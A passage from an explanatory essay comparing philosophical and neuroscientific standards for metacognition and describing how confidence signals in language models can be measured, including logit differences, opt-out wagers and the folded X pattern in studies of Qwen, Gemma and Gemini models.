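By Bayes' rule, the probability of each direction is proportional to p(X_conf | d) × P(a | X_conf, d). The last factor uses the action as evidence about the direction, because a system with information about its own tendency to act correctly can infer something from what it did.

For example, let both samples have a mean of +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the system answers "right" and X_conf is then −1, which favours "left". Given X_conf alone, the probability that the dots moved right is only 0.12. Taking the system's answer into account as well raises it to 0.35. Confidence is still below 0.5, so the system can register that it probably made a mistake. If the two samples were always identical, X_conf could never contradict the answer, and the model would reduce to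 the first-order account.

Steyvers and Peters suggest that people and language models differ in an important way. They describe human confidence as resting on a separate evaluation of the representations that produced an answer, and they think language models may not make such an evaluation unless their architecture includes it or a prompt asks for it. Carruthers could still object that Fleming and Daw's model estimates whether an action was right, and that an action such as an eye movement is not a mental state. To satisfy him, the evaluation would have to represent the judgement behind the movement.

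Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, come closer to that. They distinguish first-order representations, which are about the world, from higher-order representations, which are about properties of the first-order ones, such as how noisy they are. They propose that the brain estimates its own noise by something like Bayes' rule:

p(noise | estimate) ∝ p(estimate | noise) × p(noise)

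The first factor on the right reflects a momentary estimate of how unreliable the current representation is. The second is what the system has learned about its usual noise in such conditions. Combining them gives the uncertainty that a person experiences and reports.

Errors in the learned expectation could then explain why confidence doesn't always match accuracy. Suppose vision at the edge of the eye is very noisy 80% of the time, but the brain expects it to be that noisy only 40% of the time. If the momentary reading is twice as likely when vision is noisy as when it isn't, the correct probability of noise is 0.89, but the brain's estimate is 0.57, so it is too confident in what it sees. Winter and Peters found in 2022 that simple errors of this sort could explain mismatches between how well people saw and how well they thought they saw.

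The proposal remains largely untested, and Peters and Azimi Asrari note that most brain research has looked only for the final estimate. Azimi Asrari and Peters (2025) tried to study the learned expectation in *Characterizing higher-order representations through generative diffusion models explains human decoded neurofeedback performance*, using existing brain scans of people who were learning by trial and error to produce a target pattern of their own brain activity. An artificial network that learned to remove noise by trial and error matched the people's performance better than one trained by a standard method. This makes it more plausible that people learn about their own noise, but the evidence is indirect.

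A language model could have either ingredient without the other. For example, it might have learned that it tends to be wrong about minor awards, which would resemble the learned expectation, but have no information about whether a particular answer is wrong. By this standard, a judge should look for a signal that combines the two.

### What theories of consciousness add

Higher-order theories of consciousness require still more, because they are meant to explain why some mental states are conscious and others are not. They generally hold that a perception or thought is conscious when the system has a suitable higher-order representation of it. On David Rosenthal's version, seeing red is conscious when the person also has a thought that they are seeing red. A signal could predict errors with an AUROC of 0.95 without having any content about the system's own mental states.

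Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, as Peters and Azimi Asrari describe it, instead requires a mechanism that estimates how strong a first-order representation is and whether it came from the outside world or from imagination or noise. If the mechanism misclassifies internal noise as a real signal, the person hallucinates. Stephen Fleming's higher-order state space theory requires only the estimate of strength, and the content enters awareness when that estimate passes a threshold.

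A confidence signal can pass all the functional tests and still not be the kind of monitoring these theories describe. Confidence in a choice doesn't determine whether its content is real, since someone who pictures a red apple with their eyes closed may be certain that it is red while knowing that there is no apple. A person can also be aware that something is there without being confident about what it is, as when a driver in fog is certain that something is ahead but can't tell whether it is a car or a cow. A language model's answer-logit difference would need some further role to count as monitoring whether a perception is real, and a model that works only on text may have no perceptions to monitor.

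Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, derived 14 indicators for assessing AI systems from several scientific theories of consciousness. One indicator, which draws on Lau's theory, is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. Their successor article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also treats indicators as evidence that should shift our estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious, not as proof. Even if a system clearly satisfied this indicator, that result would carry only as much weight as the theory behind it, and confidence about answers to quiz questions does not obviously satisfy it.

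### A thermostat that logs its errors

A simple thermostat helps show how much these standards differ. It turns on the heating when its sensor reads below 20°C. An hour later, a more accurate thermometer shows whether the decision was right, and the thermostat records the result. It has recorded 12 errors in its last 200 decisions, an error rate of 6%.

The log fails on statistical grounds alone, because it gives every decision the same 94% chance of being right. That may be well calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it doesn't separate right decisions from wrong ones. The thermostat would do better to use the distance between each reading and 20°C. If the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and all temperatures are equally likely beforehand, a reading of 19.9°C gives a probability of 0.58 that the room is really too cold, and a reading of 19°C gives 0.98. This probability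 does separate right decisions from wrong ones, but it is about the room, while the log is about the thermostat's own decisions. Being informative and being about the system are therefore separate properties, and a signal can have either one without the other.

Carruthers would reject both versions, since a thermostat has no mental states to represent. Proust would reject the log because keeping a room warm is not a cognitive activity and the log doesn't regulate anything. If the device took a second reading whenever its confidence was low, it would at least be seeking information, but would still have no feelings to guide it. The log fails Shea's standard because no other part of the device uses it, but that is easy to fix. If the thermostat used its errors to learn that its sensor reads 0.3 degrees too low, and raised later readings to match, the correction signal would be structured much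 like a reward prediction error.

The log also fails Fleming and Daw's standard, because the accurate thermometer reports only after the event. With a second sensor that gave its reading at the time of the decision, the device could use a few lines of code to compute the probability that its own decision was right. Rosenthal's theory requires a thought, which neither version of the device has. A circuit that distinguished real temperature readings from electrical noise would roughly resemble the monitoring indicator of Butlin, Long and colleagues, if we counted a temperature reading as a perception. But the circuit seems unlikely to bring the thermostat much closer to consciousness. Passing any of the more functional standards therefore shows how a signal works, but by itself gives little support to the idea that the system has a mind.

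The table compares each position with the six properties from the animal recordings. The matches are interpretations, since none of the positions was originally stated in terms of these properties. Neither the folded X nor transfer to new tasks is decisive for any position, though both help to show that a signal is confidence and not something else.

| Position | Properties it needs from the animal work | What else it requires | What would not be enough |
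|---|---|---|---|
| Carruthers and Williams | None is decisive | The signal represents one of the system's own mental states | Opting out accurately |
| Proust | Predicts errors trial by trial; controls behaviour | The signal draws on cues from the system's own cognitive activity and guides it flexibly through feelings | A number that only a researcher can read out |
| Shea | Controls behaviour or learning in a way that evaluates or revises another representation | The signal's correctness depends on the content of that representation | Predicting errors without being used |
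| Fleming and Daw | Predicts errors trial by trial; partly separable from the choice | The system infers whether its own action was right, and can conclude that it was probably wrong | The size of the decision variable alone |
| Rosenthal | None is decisive | A thought that one is in a particular mental state | Any degree of accuracy in predicting errors |
| Lau | None is decisive | A mechanism that judges whether a perceptual representation is real, imagined or noise | Confidence in a choice between answers |
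| Fleming's state space theory | None is decisive | A mechanism that judges the strength of a first-order representation | Confidence about which answer is right |
| Butlin, Long and colleagues | Reliability monitoring, applied to perception | Support from other indicators before drawing conclusions about consciousness | Passing this one indicator |

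## Choosing a signal in the model and a task that measures confidence

Whichever standard a judge adopts, testing a language model requires a numerical signal of its confidence and a task in which confidence should make a difference. A poor signal can miss information that the model has, and a model that only recognises hard questions can appear to assess its own answers if the task is poorly chosen.

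### Five candidate signals

| Signal | What it measures | Access it needs | Closest animal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-logit difference | How strongly the model favours one answer over the other | Logits or log probabilities | The decision variable, as read from LIP firing |
| Calibrated answer probability | The same preference, rescaled to match how often the model is right | Logits or log probabilities, plus questions with known answers | The chance of being correct that Kiani and Shadlen's model computes from evidence and time |
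| Verbal confidence | The grade or percentage that the model gives its answer | Text only | None; people's confidence ratings come closest |
| Agreement across samples | How often repeated runs give the same answer | Text only, but many runs | How consistently an animal makes the same choice about one stimulus |
| Direction in internal activity | A weighted sum of the model's activations | The model's files | A decoder applied to recorded neurons |

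The answer-logit difference is the obvious first choice when a question has two possible answers, because its sign shows which answer the model prefers. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main signal. Log probabilities work equally well, because softmax divides the exponentiated logits of both answers by the same sum, so the difference between the log probabilities equals the difference between the logits. But some companies release neither logits nor log probabilities. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) got no log probabilities from several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

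The difference can also reflect a bias towards one letter. Suppose a model answers M or V, the evidence favours "left" by 1.0, and the model has a bias of 0.6 towards M. The difference in favour of "left" is then 1.6 when M stands for left and 0.4 when V stands for left. Presenting the item both ways and averaging the results gives the correct 1.0. Kumaran and colleagues did this in one of their tasks.

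Logits are harder to use as a confidence signal in models that write out their reasoning, because they become extreme once the reasoning has stated the answer. Kumaran and colleagues therefore cut off the reasoning of Gemini Flash 3, a Google reasoning model, at 90% of its length and had the model answer from what it had written so far. Accuracy did not differ significantly from when the model finished its reasoning, and the logit difference still took intermediate values.

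A calibrated answer probability is the same signal on a more useful scale. Researchers choose the constant for temperature scaling on one set of trials and check the resulting probabilities on another. They need this step when the task involves a bet, because they can't directly compare a logit difference of 3 with a sure reward of 0.55.

Verbal confidence is available for any model that produces text. Steyvers and Peters report that it tends to separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do. They also describe a mixed method, P(true), which asks the model in a separate question whether the answer it just gave is true, and uses the probability it gives to "true" rather than "false" as the signal. Ackerman distrusts self-reports because models have learned from so much human writing that they can describe an inner state convincingly without drawing on one.

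Agreement across samples also works without logits. Ackerman used it for three of Anthropic's models, running each multiple-choice question repeatedly and treating the frequency of an answer as its probability. For a one-token answer at a temperature of 1, that frequency estimates the softmax probability. If the true value is 0.8, an estimate from twenty runs will typically be off by about 0.09. Steyvers and Peters compare the method to Koriat's proposal that people feel certain when the answers that come to mind agree.

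To read a direction in internal activity, researchers multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. They can choose the weights by comparing the activations behind right and wrong answers. A large model has thousands of activations at each layer, so some set of weights will separate almost any small batch of trials by chance. Researchers therefore have to check the weights on new questions. Even then, the model may not use the information. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) addresses this by having a model score its own sentences 0 or 1 according to its activity along a chosen direction. The model has to work out the direction from examples, so the researchers kept the instruction for each sentence neutral ("say something") to avoid revealing it.

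The answer-logit difference is the best choice for a first test because it allows the most direct comparison with LIP. However, it is the preference that produced the answer, so on its own it can't support a claim that the model evaluates its answers separately. That claim would require verbal confidence or an internal direction. The judge should also commit to a signal before seeing the results, because one of the five signals may look good by luck.

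### When opting out pays

In a post-decision wager, the payoffs determine how confident an animal should be before it risks its choice. Let a correct choice earn 1, an error cost k and the sure bet earn s. With confidence c, risking the choice earns c − k(1 − c) on average, so opting out pays when

c < (s + k) / (1 + k)

If errors carry no penalty and the sure bet earns 0.55, the threshold is 0.55. If each error carries a penalty of 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.75 / 1.2 = 0.625.

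The penalty for an error is easy to overlook. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) offered a monkey a sure bet worth about 55% of the juice for a correct choice, and gave it a five-second time-out for an error. They fitted a model to its behaviour, in which the monkey declined the sure bet when its probability of being correct was above 0.63. This threshold would be optimal if the time-out was as bad as losing about a fifth of the juice for a correct choice, although a dislike of risk could also explain why it was higher than 0.55.

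The sure bet has to be worth more than a guess. If errors carry no penalty and the sure bet earns only 0.4 of the reward for a correct choice, an animal whose confidence never falls below 0.5 should never opt out, and it will seem to have no confidence signal.

Animals learn the payoffs by experiencing them, and an artificial system can too. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* trained an artificial network on a version of the monkeys' task, with a sure option worth 0.7 of the reward for a correct choice. Training adjusted the network to earn as much reward as possible, so the payoffs directly shaped its behavior. But unless developers have trained a language model on the payoffs, a prompt saying "an error costs 0.2 points" is only an instruction, and the model doesn't gain or lose anything by its answer.

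Kumaran and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They told it to abstain unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct, and added that abstaining would disappoint the user. They chose 60% by trial and error, because laxer prompts made the model answer almost every time and stricter ones made it abstain almost every time. Even so, it abstained on 87.7% of trials, though its original answers were right 92.2% of the time. The model was not treating 60% as a threshold on a well-calibrated probability. A model's abstention rate is therefore poor evidence of its confidence, and researchers should look at which trials it abstains on.

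Ackerman's Delegate Game tests a model's confidence without naming a threshold. The model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The teammate acts as the sure bet. If it is right 55% of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own confidence is below 0.55. The model has to estimate the teammate's accuracy from examples, so a bad decision could come from misjudging the teammate. Some models were also very reluctant to delegate, even when the teammate had answered every example correctly.

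### Opting out, waiting and rating

An opt-out response shows that confidence was below a threshold, but not how far below. In the monkeys' task, it also hides the choice the animal would have made. With a language model, researchers can avoid this second problem by collecting the answer first and then offering the chance to withhold it.

Waiting time gives a graded measure of confidence while still recording the animal's choice. Researchers have used it in rats, and Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) used it in monkeys in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*. They varied the required wait and withheld the reward on about a fifth of the trials, called catch trials, because a reward ends the wait before experimenters can see how long the animal would have kept waiting.

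In *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans*, rats and people spent longer responding for an option that gave rewards more often, so waiting can reflect an expectation of reward that has nothing to do with judging a stimulus. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* (2019) describes a way to separate confidence from accuracy. The experimenters showed rats striped patterns in visual noise and varied the overall contrast and the ratio of pattern to noise. This let them find pairs of stimuli that the rats judged equally accurately but with different confidence.

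A language model has no natural equivalent of waiting, since it loses nothing during a delay and has no other reward to pursue in the meantime. A rating scale is easier to transfer. Zylberberg and colleagues had people report a direction and their confidence with a single gaze. Looking at the left or right target gave the direction and the height of the gaze gave the confidence, so every trial produced a choice and a graded rating. But unlike a bet, the rating carried no penalty for carelessness, and Ackerman's worry about self-reports would apply to a model's ratings too. The best option is to collect an answer and its logits, then offer the model a chance to withhold the answer, and treat any verbal rating as a separate measurement.

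### Varying the evidence at a fixed difficulty

Researchers can test whether confidence predicts errors at a fixed difficulty only if confidence varies while the difficulty stays the same. In animals this happens naturally, because the same stimulus produces slightly different neural activity each time. The ideal-observer model that Kumaran and colleagues use writes the decision variable as

d = Δ + ε

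where Δ is the strength of the evidence, with its sign showing which answer it favours, and ε is internal noise. A deterministic language model has no such noise. It computes the same logits whenever it gets the same input, so showing it one image a thousand times gives a thousand copies of one trial.

To solve this, they make many images that have the same evidence strength but differ in irrelevant detail. In the contrast task, the model sees two patches of visual noise and judges which has the higher contrast. If the difference in contrast, Δ, is 0.10, the left patch has a contrast of 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23 and the right patch 0.28 + 0.05 = 0.33. Each trial uses new random patterns, scaled to the required contrasts. In a second task, the model compares two circles, each shifted by up to six pixels horizontally and vertically without changing size. In a third, it judges whether a shape is more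 angular or more round. The shape's position varies by up to six pixels and its side length by up to 6%.

The researchers then group the trials by evidence strength and test whether a larger logit difference goes with higher accuracy within each group. Suppose the model answers 80% of the trials in one group correctly. If the signal tracks only the strength of the evidence, accuracy should be about 80% for both the larger and the smaller logit differences. If the signal also carries information about the particular trial, accuracy might be 90% for the larger differences and 70% for the smaller ones.

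Difficulty is harder to hold constant for questions of fact. Kumaran and colleagues also had models judge which of two cities has more people, and defined the strength of the evidence as the base-2 logarithm of the population ratio. By this measure, cities of 2 million and 1 million people are as hard to compare as cities of 10 million and 5 million. But a model has probably read more about the bigger cities, so the second pair may be easier. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio is a noisy proxy for the evidence the model uses. A positive result with cities is therefore weaker evidence of a trial-specific signal than a positive result with noise patches.

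The main limit of the remedy is that all the variation comes from the input. Kiani and Shadlen could replay identical dots and attribute the remaining variation to the monkey, but showing a deterministic model the same image again produces no variation. The details that change between images don't affect the right answer, but they may affect how hard the image is for the model. If a model tends to misjudge circles that are slightly too far left, anyone who had noticed this could predict its errors from the image alone. Researchers can check for this by including the circles' positions in the analysis and seeing whether the logit difference still predicts errors.

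Irrelevant variation in the stimulus can also affect confidence. Zylberberg and colleagues made the share of dots moving together fluctuate from one video frame to the next while keeping its average the same. The monkey's accuracy hardly changed, but it turned down the sure bet more often, especially when the motion was weak. They suggest that the extra noise pushed the running total away from zero faster, and that the monkey interpreted the total without allowing for the noise. Varying some images more than others could change a model's confidence too, so researchers should use the same amount of variation at every evidence strength.

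Sampling at a higher temperature adds noise after the logits have formed. If the logit difference is 1, the model gives its preferred answer on 73% of draws at a temperature of 1 and on 62% at a temperature of 2. The logit difference is the same on every draw, so it cannot predict which draws will be wrong. The draw changes only the choice, whereas in an animal the same fluctuation can change both the choice and the confidence. When a model reasons before answering, sampling can also change the logits for the final answer, because each sampled token becomes part of the input.

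### Ruling out a learned response to hard items

Even in a well-designed wager, the animal may simply have learned which stimuli to avoid. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, illustrates this with a dolphin that pressed one paddle for a 2,100 Hz tone and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one, and it used this paddle more as the tones got closer to 2,100 Hz. The dolphin might have felt unsure, but it could also have learned this pattern by trial and error if its answers near 2,100 Hz earned a reward about half the time and the third paddle led to an almost certain reward.

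Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008) used formal models to confirm that the worry is justified. Directly rewarding the "uncertain" response encourages simple learning of this kind, and an aversion to stimuli that have led to errors can also encourage it. The first objection applies to the monkeys' sure target, because choosing it always earned a drink.

Hampton describes two other ways an animal could opt out without introspection. It could respond to its own hesitation, or the responses could compete, so that the animal opts out whenever its urge to answer is weak. For example, if a language model's "I don't know" option always has a logit of 2, the model will answer when its best answer has a logit of 3 and opt out when its best answer has a logit of 1.5, without assessing that answer any further. Researchers can remove this direct competition by offering the choice to opt out before or after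 the answer. Ackerman found that models could still succeed when they produced only a decision to answer or delegate. In a language model, the equivalent of hesitation is hedging in its earlier answer, which researchers can prevent by restricting that answer to one letter.

Comparing trials of equal difficulty is a stronger control. If an animal opts out because of a stimulus's reward history, it should be no more accurate on the trials it keeps, since that history is the same whether it keeps the trial or opts out. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys were more accurate on the trials they kept, which counts against this explanation. But they might have learned by association to avoid any motion that looked ambiguous, and noise could make the same dots look ambiguous on one trial and clear on another. They would then still have been using trial-specific information, as a confidence signal requires.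 For a model, the equivalent is a comparison within groups of equal evidence strength.

Another control is to withhold feedback. Couchman and colleagues (2010) found that monkeys went on avoiding the hardest trials without feedback after each one. *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals* (Le Pelley, 2012) argued that simple reinforcement learning could explain this result as well. *Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) had already argued that associative mechanisms explain some of the field's important results poorly. More recent papers still differ on this. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain primates' behaviour, while *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020) treats such learning as a possible explanation of the animal results. The 2020 paper adds that even a second-order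 computation could be automatic and learned through reinforcement, so evidence of learning doesn't rule out metacognition.

Testing a language model doesn't change its weights, but feedback earlier in a conversation can act like a reward history, so researchers should leave out feedback on the model's own answers. Leaving it out doesn't remove the effects of training, in which developers may have taught the model to decline certain kinds of question.

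New items make learned responses to particular stimuli less useful. In a 2001 experiment that Hampton describes, monkeys saw a image that was new that day and, after a delay but before seeing the memory test, chose whether to take it. On some trials, the experimenter showed no image, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. Researchers could similarly ask a model about a passage they have removed from the prompt, or write new questions after the model is trained. They should also vary the prompt's layout and wording because, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), prompt templates, surface wording and benchmark-specific shortcuts can produce apparent gains in metacognition. Transfer to a different kind of task is a harder test.

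A question-only baseline tests whether the model has information that an outsider lacks. Hampton points out that a friend could judge about as well as you could whether you can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, but not whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. To apply this to a model, researchers predict its errors from the question alone, then check whether adding the model's confidence signal improves the prediction.

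Ackerman used a related check on decisions to delegate. He controlled for topic, question length, the share of non-letter characters, and human difficulty ratings where he had them. For models that returned token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. These cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty or accuracy did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions the models tended to get right. For instance, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they did better than average on them.

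A baseline like this rules out only the cues it includes. A confidence signal might predict a model's errors better than question length and topic do, but no better than a separate language model that reads the whole question. The fairest baseline is the strongest predictor that researchers can build without access to the tested model's answer or activations on that question.

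## Testing how confidence differs between right and wrong answers

A signal that predicts errors will usually be lower when the answer is wrong. The folded X, which Kepecs and colleagues found in rats, is a more specific prediction that confidence should rise on correct answers and fall on wrong ones as the evidence gets stronger. Researchers can test for this pattern in any model that produces both an answer and a measure of confidence. The prediction follows from the definition of statistical decision confidence only under certain assumptions about the evidence and the noise, so what a pass or a failure means depends on whether those assumptions hold.

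### Why errors on easy trials are near misses

Take a choice between "left" and "right" where the correct answer is "right". As in the ideal-observer model, the decision variable d is the strength of the evidence, s, plus noise, and its sign determines the answer. Let the noise follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Confidence is some rising function of |d|, so the averages of |d| are enough to show the pattern:

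average |d| when correct = s + φ(s) / Φ(s)

average |d| when wrong = −s + φ(s) / (1 − Φ(s))

Here φ(s) is the height of the standard normal curve at s, and Φ(s) is the area under the curve to the left of s, which is also the system's accuracy.

| Strength of evidence | Accuracy | Average distance from zero, correct answers | Average distance from zero, errors | Errors more than 1 from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
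| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 14% |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 | 6% |

At an evidence strength of 2, an error requires noise below −2, which is rare. Noise below −3 is much rarer, so on most of these errors the decision variable ends up just below zero. With no evidence either way, ordinary noise is enough to move the variable well away from zero, so the system can be quite confident in an answer that is wrong half the time.

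Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016) proved in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence* that the pattern doesn't depend on the noise having this particular shape. Their proof assumes that the same rule converts the decision variable into confidence at every evidence strength, and that stronger evidence makes low-confidence errors steadily more common relative to high-confidence ones.

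The first assumption fails if trials come in blocks of equal difficulty, because the subject can learn how hard the current block is. In a block with no evidence, a well-informed subject would have a confidence of 0.5 on every trial, so confidence on errors could not fall below that as the blocks got easier. Experimenters therefore need to mix evidence strengths at random. A language model that gets each item in a separate prompt can't learn the difficulty from the order of items, but it might if several items share one conversation.

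### Why neutral evidence can give an average confidence of 0.75

Hangya and colleagues also derived an average confidence of 0.75 for trials with no evidence. They assumed that the noise is symmetric, that the decision variable fully determines the choice, and that the experiment uses all evidence strengths equally often across a wide range. An ideal observer's confidence is then Φ(|d|), so a decision variable of 0.67 gives a confidence of 0.75. On trials with no evidence, |d| is below 0.67 half the time, so confidence is below 0.75 half the time. Confidence on these trials is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, which makes the average 0.75.

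The observer is right only half the time on neutral trials, but it doesn't know which trials are neutral. Across the whole experiment, its choices with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, because most of them come from trials with real evidence. High confidence on unanswerable items alone therefore doesn't show that the signal is badly calibrated.

People produce both patterns. In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence* (Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, 2016), five people listened to a stream of clicks in each ear, said which was faster, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The rates ranged from 50 clicks per second in both ears to 65 in one and 35 in the other. Over 22,427 trials, confidence in wrong answers fell as the evidence got stronger, and confidence averaged about 3, the middle of the scale, when the rates were equal. Another 27 people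 showed the same patterns when they judged, without feedback, which of two countries had the larger population.

Nevertheless, 0.75 is a poor pass mark. *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) shows that this value no longer holds if the evidence varies in discrete steps, as it does in many experiments. For example, if the only evidence strengths were +0.5 and −0.5, a decision variable of 0.67 would give a confidence of 0.66 instead of 0.75. An answer-logit difference also has to be calibrated before it can be compared with 0.75. The directions of the two slopes are easier to test.

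### Running the test

1. Choose strengths that take accuracy from near chance to near perfect. Present them in random order, with many different items at each strength.
2. Group the trials by strength, and check that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy within each group. A logistic regression can do this if it gives each group its own baseline.
3. Code correct answers as 1 and errors as 0, and fit

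 signal = b₀ + b₁ × strength + b₂ × correct + b₃ × strength × correct

The slope is b₁ on errors and b₁ + b₃ on correct answers. The folded X requires b₁ to be negative and b₁ + b₃ to be positive. Reporting the interaction, b₃, alone is not enough to establish this pattern, because a positive b₃ shows only that the two slopes differ. It would also be positive if confidence rose steeply on correct answers and gently on errors.

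Errors are scarce at high strengths, where the prediction is most distinctive. In the example above, 1,000 trials at each strength would give about 159 errors at a strength of 1 but only 23 at a strength of 2. The difference in average confidence between these two groups of errors, 0.53 and 0.37, would be about twice its standard error, so the experiment could easily miss it. With 10,000 trials at each strength, the difference would be about six times its standard error. Running many trials is easy with a language model, so there is little reason to test the error slope on only a few dozen errors.

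A preference for one answer can also distort the error slope. Suppose each answer is correct equally often, but a bias adds 1 to the decision variable in favour of the answer "right". The average |d| on errors is then 1.17, 0.78 and 0.52 at strengths of 0, 1 and 2. It falls more steeply than it would without the bias because many errors on weak trials are now confident answers of "right". Researchers should remove the bias by presenting each item both ways and averaging, or measure strength from the point where the model is equally likely to choose either answer.

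Broad groups cause another problem in the second step. If a group contains strengths from 0.1 to 0.2, the signal could predict accuracy within that group just because it is larger for stronger items. Adding the exact strength to the regression controls for this.

### What language models did

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues applied four tests to the answer-logit difference. They first checked that the model chose an answer more often as the evidence for it grew, and that the signed logit difference rose with the signed evidence. These two tests show only that the logits reflect the evidence. They then checked whether a larger difference predicted higher accuracy when evidence strength was fixed, and whether the folded X pattern appeared.

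Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly, while Gemini Flash 3 reasoned first. Qwen passed all four tests on the contrast, circle-size and shape tasks. On the contrast task, evidence strength alone predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.907 for the logit difference alone and 0.926 for the two together. When the difference in contrast between the patches grew by 0.1, the average logit difference rose by about 0.81 on correct answers and fell by about 0.11 on errors.

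The table gives the slopes for selected models and tasks. Only the signs are comparable between rows, because the units vary between tasks and the scale of the logits varies between models.

| Model | Task | Slope on correct answers | Slope on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Circle size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Contrast | +48.74 | Flat |
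| Gemma 3 12B | Shape | +58.77 | −34.62 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Contrast | +58.51 | −12.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Shape | +150.94 | −34.55 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Contrast | +13.84 | −19.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | City populations | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | City populations | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Counting in blurred scenes | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Counting in blurred scenes | +1.18 | −0.09 |
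| Qwen 2.5 7B | Finding an object in blurred scenes | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Finding an object in blurred scenes | +0.62 | +0.14 |

Gemma 3's confidence on errors stayed flat on the contrast task, the exception among the simple visual tasks. Kumaran and colleagues treat this as neutral because the slope neither fell, as predicted, nor rose. That seems fair, since a larger logit difference still predicted accuracy at a fixed strength, but the result doesn't confirm the prediction. They also left out Gemma 4's results on circle size, where the model was right only 50.9% of the time because it strongly favoured one answer.

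In the shape task, an answer counted as correct if it matched the model's own boundary between angular and round, which the researchers had estimated first. On a scale from 0 for a square to 1 for a circle, the boundary was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma 3, so a shape at 0.5 counted as angular for Qwen and round for Gemma 3. The confidence signal therefore predicted when a model's answer would depart from its usual way of sorting shapes, not when it would be wrong about an independent fact.

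The city-population task does have independent answers. Qwen got 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons right. The population ratio predicted its individual choices only weakly, but the folded X still appeared. With each doubling of the ratio, the logit difference rose by 0.30 on correct answers and fell by 0.15 on errors. Gemma 3, which was 60.5% accurate, showed a sharper version of the pattern. When the researchers added the exact population ratio to Gemma's within-group regression, the effect of the logit difference hardly changed, so the width of the groups doesn't explain that result.

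Yet the logit difference was poor at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of only 0.59 for both models. The folded X describes how a signal changes with the evidence, but a signal can show this pattern and still be too noisy to rely on. The AUROC is therefore more useful than the folded X for deciding whether to trust a model's answers about cities.

Stated confidence has been tested less thoroughly. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) compared people with GPT-4 on 60 questions and measured how easy each question was by its rate of correct answers, adjusted for guessing. This measure is practical when the evidence can't be measured directly, and it fits Hangya and colleagues' definition, which accepts any measure that rises with accuracy. People were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, though their confidence in wrong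 answers rose for the easiest quarter of the questions. GPT-4's confidence differed less between right and wrong answers, and the difference varied with the answer format. The easiest quarter contains only 15 questions, and they produce the fewest errors, so the results for those questions deserve little weight for people or for GPT-4.

### When the pattern is missing

The pattern disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues tested complex scenes. They showed Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 computer-generated pictures of objects, blurred by different amounts to vary the difficulty, and asked whether two groups had equal numbers or whether a certain object was present. The logit difference still helped predict which answers were right, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072 over the amount of blur alone. But on errors, they describe its slope as roughly flat in three of the four combinations of model and task,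 and slightly positive for Qwen's counting.

Their explanation is that the folded X is a prediction about a particular kind of decision, in which the experimenter knows what the evidence is and how it feeds into the choice. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, and nobody knows how it changes the model's decision variable. The model may also use information that the experimenter has left out. They give the example of a memory task in which a model must say which of two items it has seen more often during the experiment. If it can't separate this from how familiar the items were beforehand, its decision variable becomes

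d = familiarity from the experiment + earlier familiarity + noise

A famous item could then lead the model to make a confident error even when the experiment strongly favoured the other item. The model's confidence might be sensible given the evidence it used, but the folded X could vanish when researchers plot confidence against familiarity from the experiment alone.

This is a reasonable explanation of how the pattern could go missing, and they conclude only that the blurred scenes neither confirm nor refute their claim. But the explanation also makes the test harder to fail. For cities, they counted the folded X in the model's favour, but if it had been missing, they could have blamed the population ratio, which is also only a rough proxy for the model's evidence.

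Another weakness of Qwen's results on the blurred scenes is that the model was so inclined to say "yes" that the researchers analysed only questions where "yes" was correct. Every correct answer was therefore "yes" and every error "no", so a difference between right and wrong answers could partly reflect the difference between saying "yes" and saying "no".

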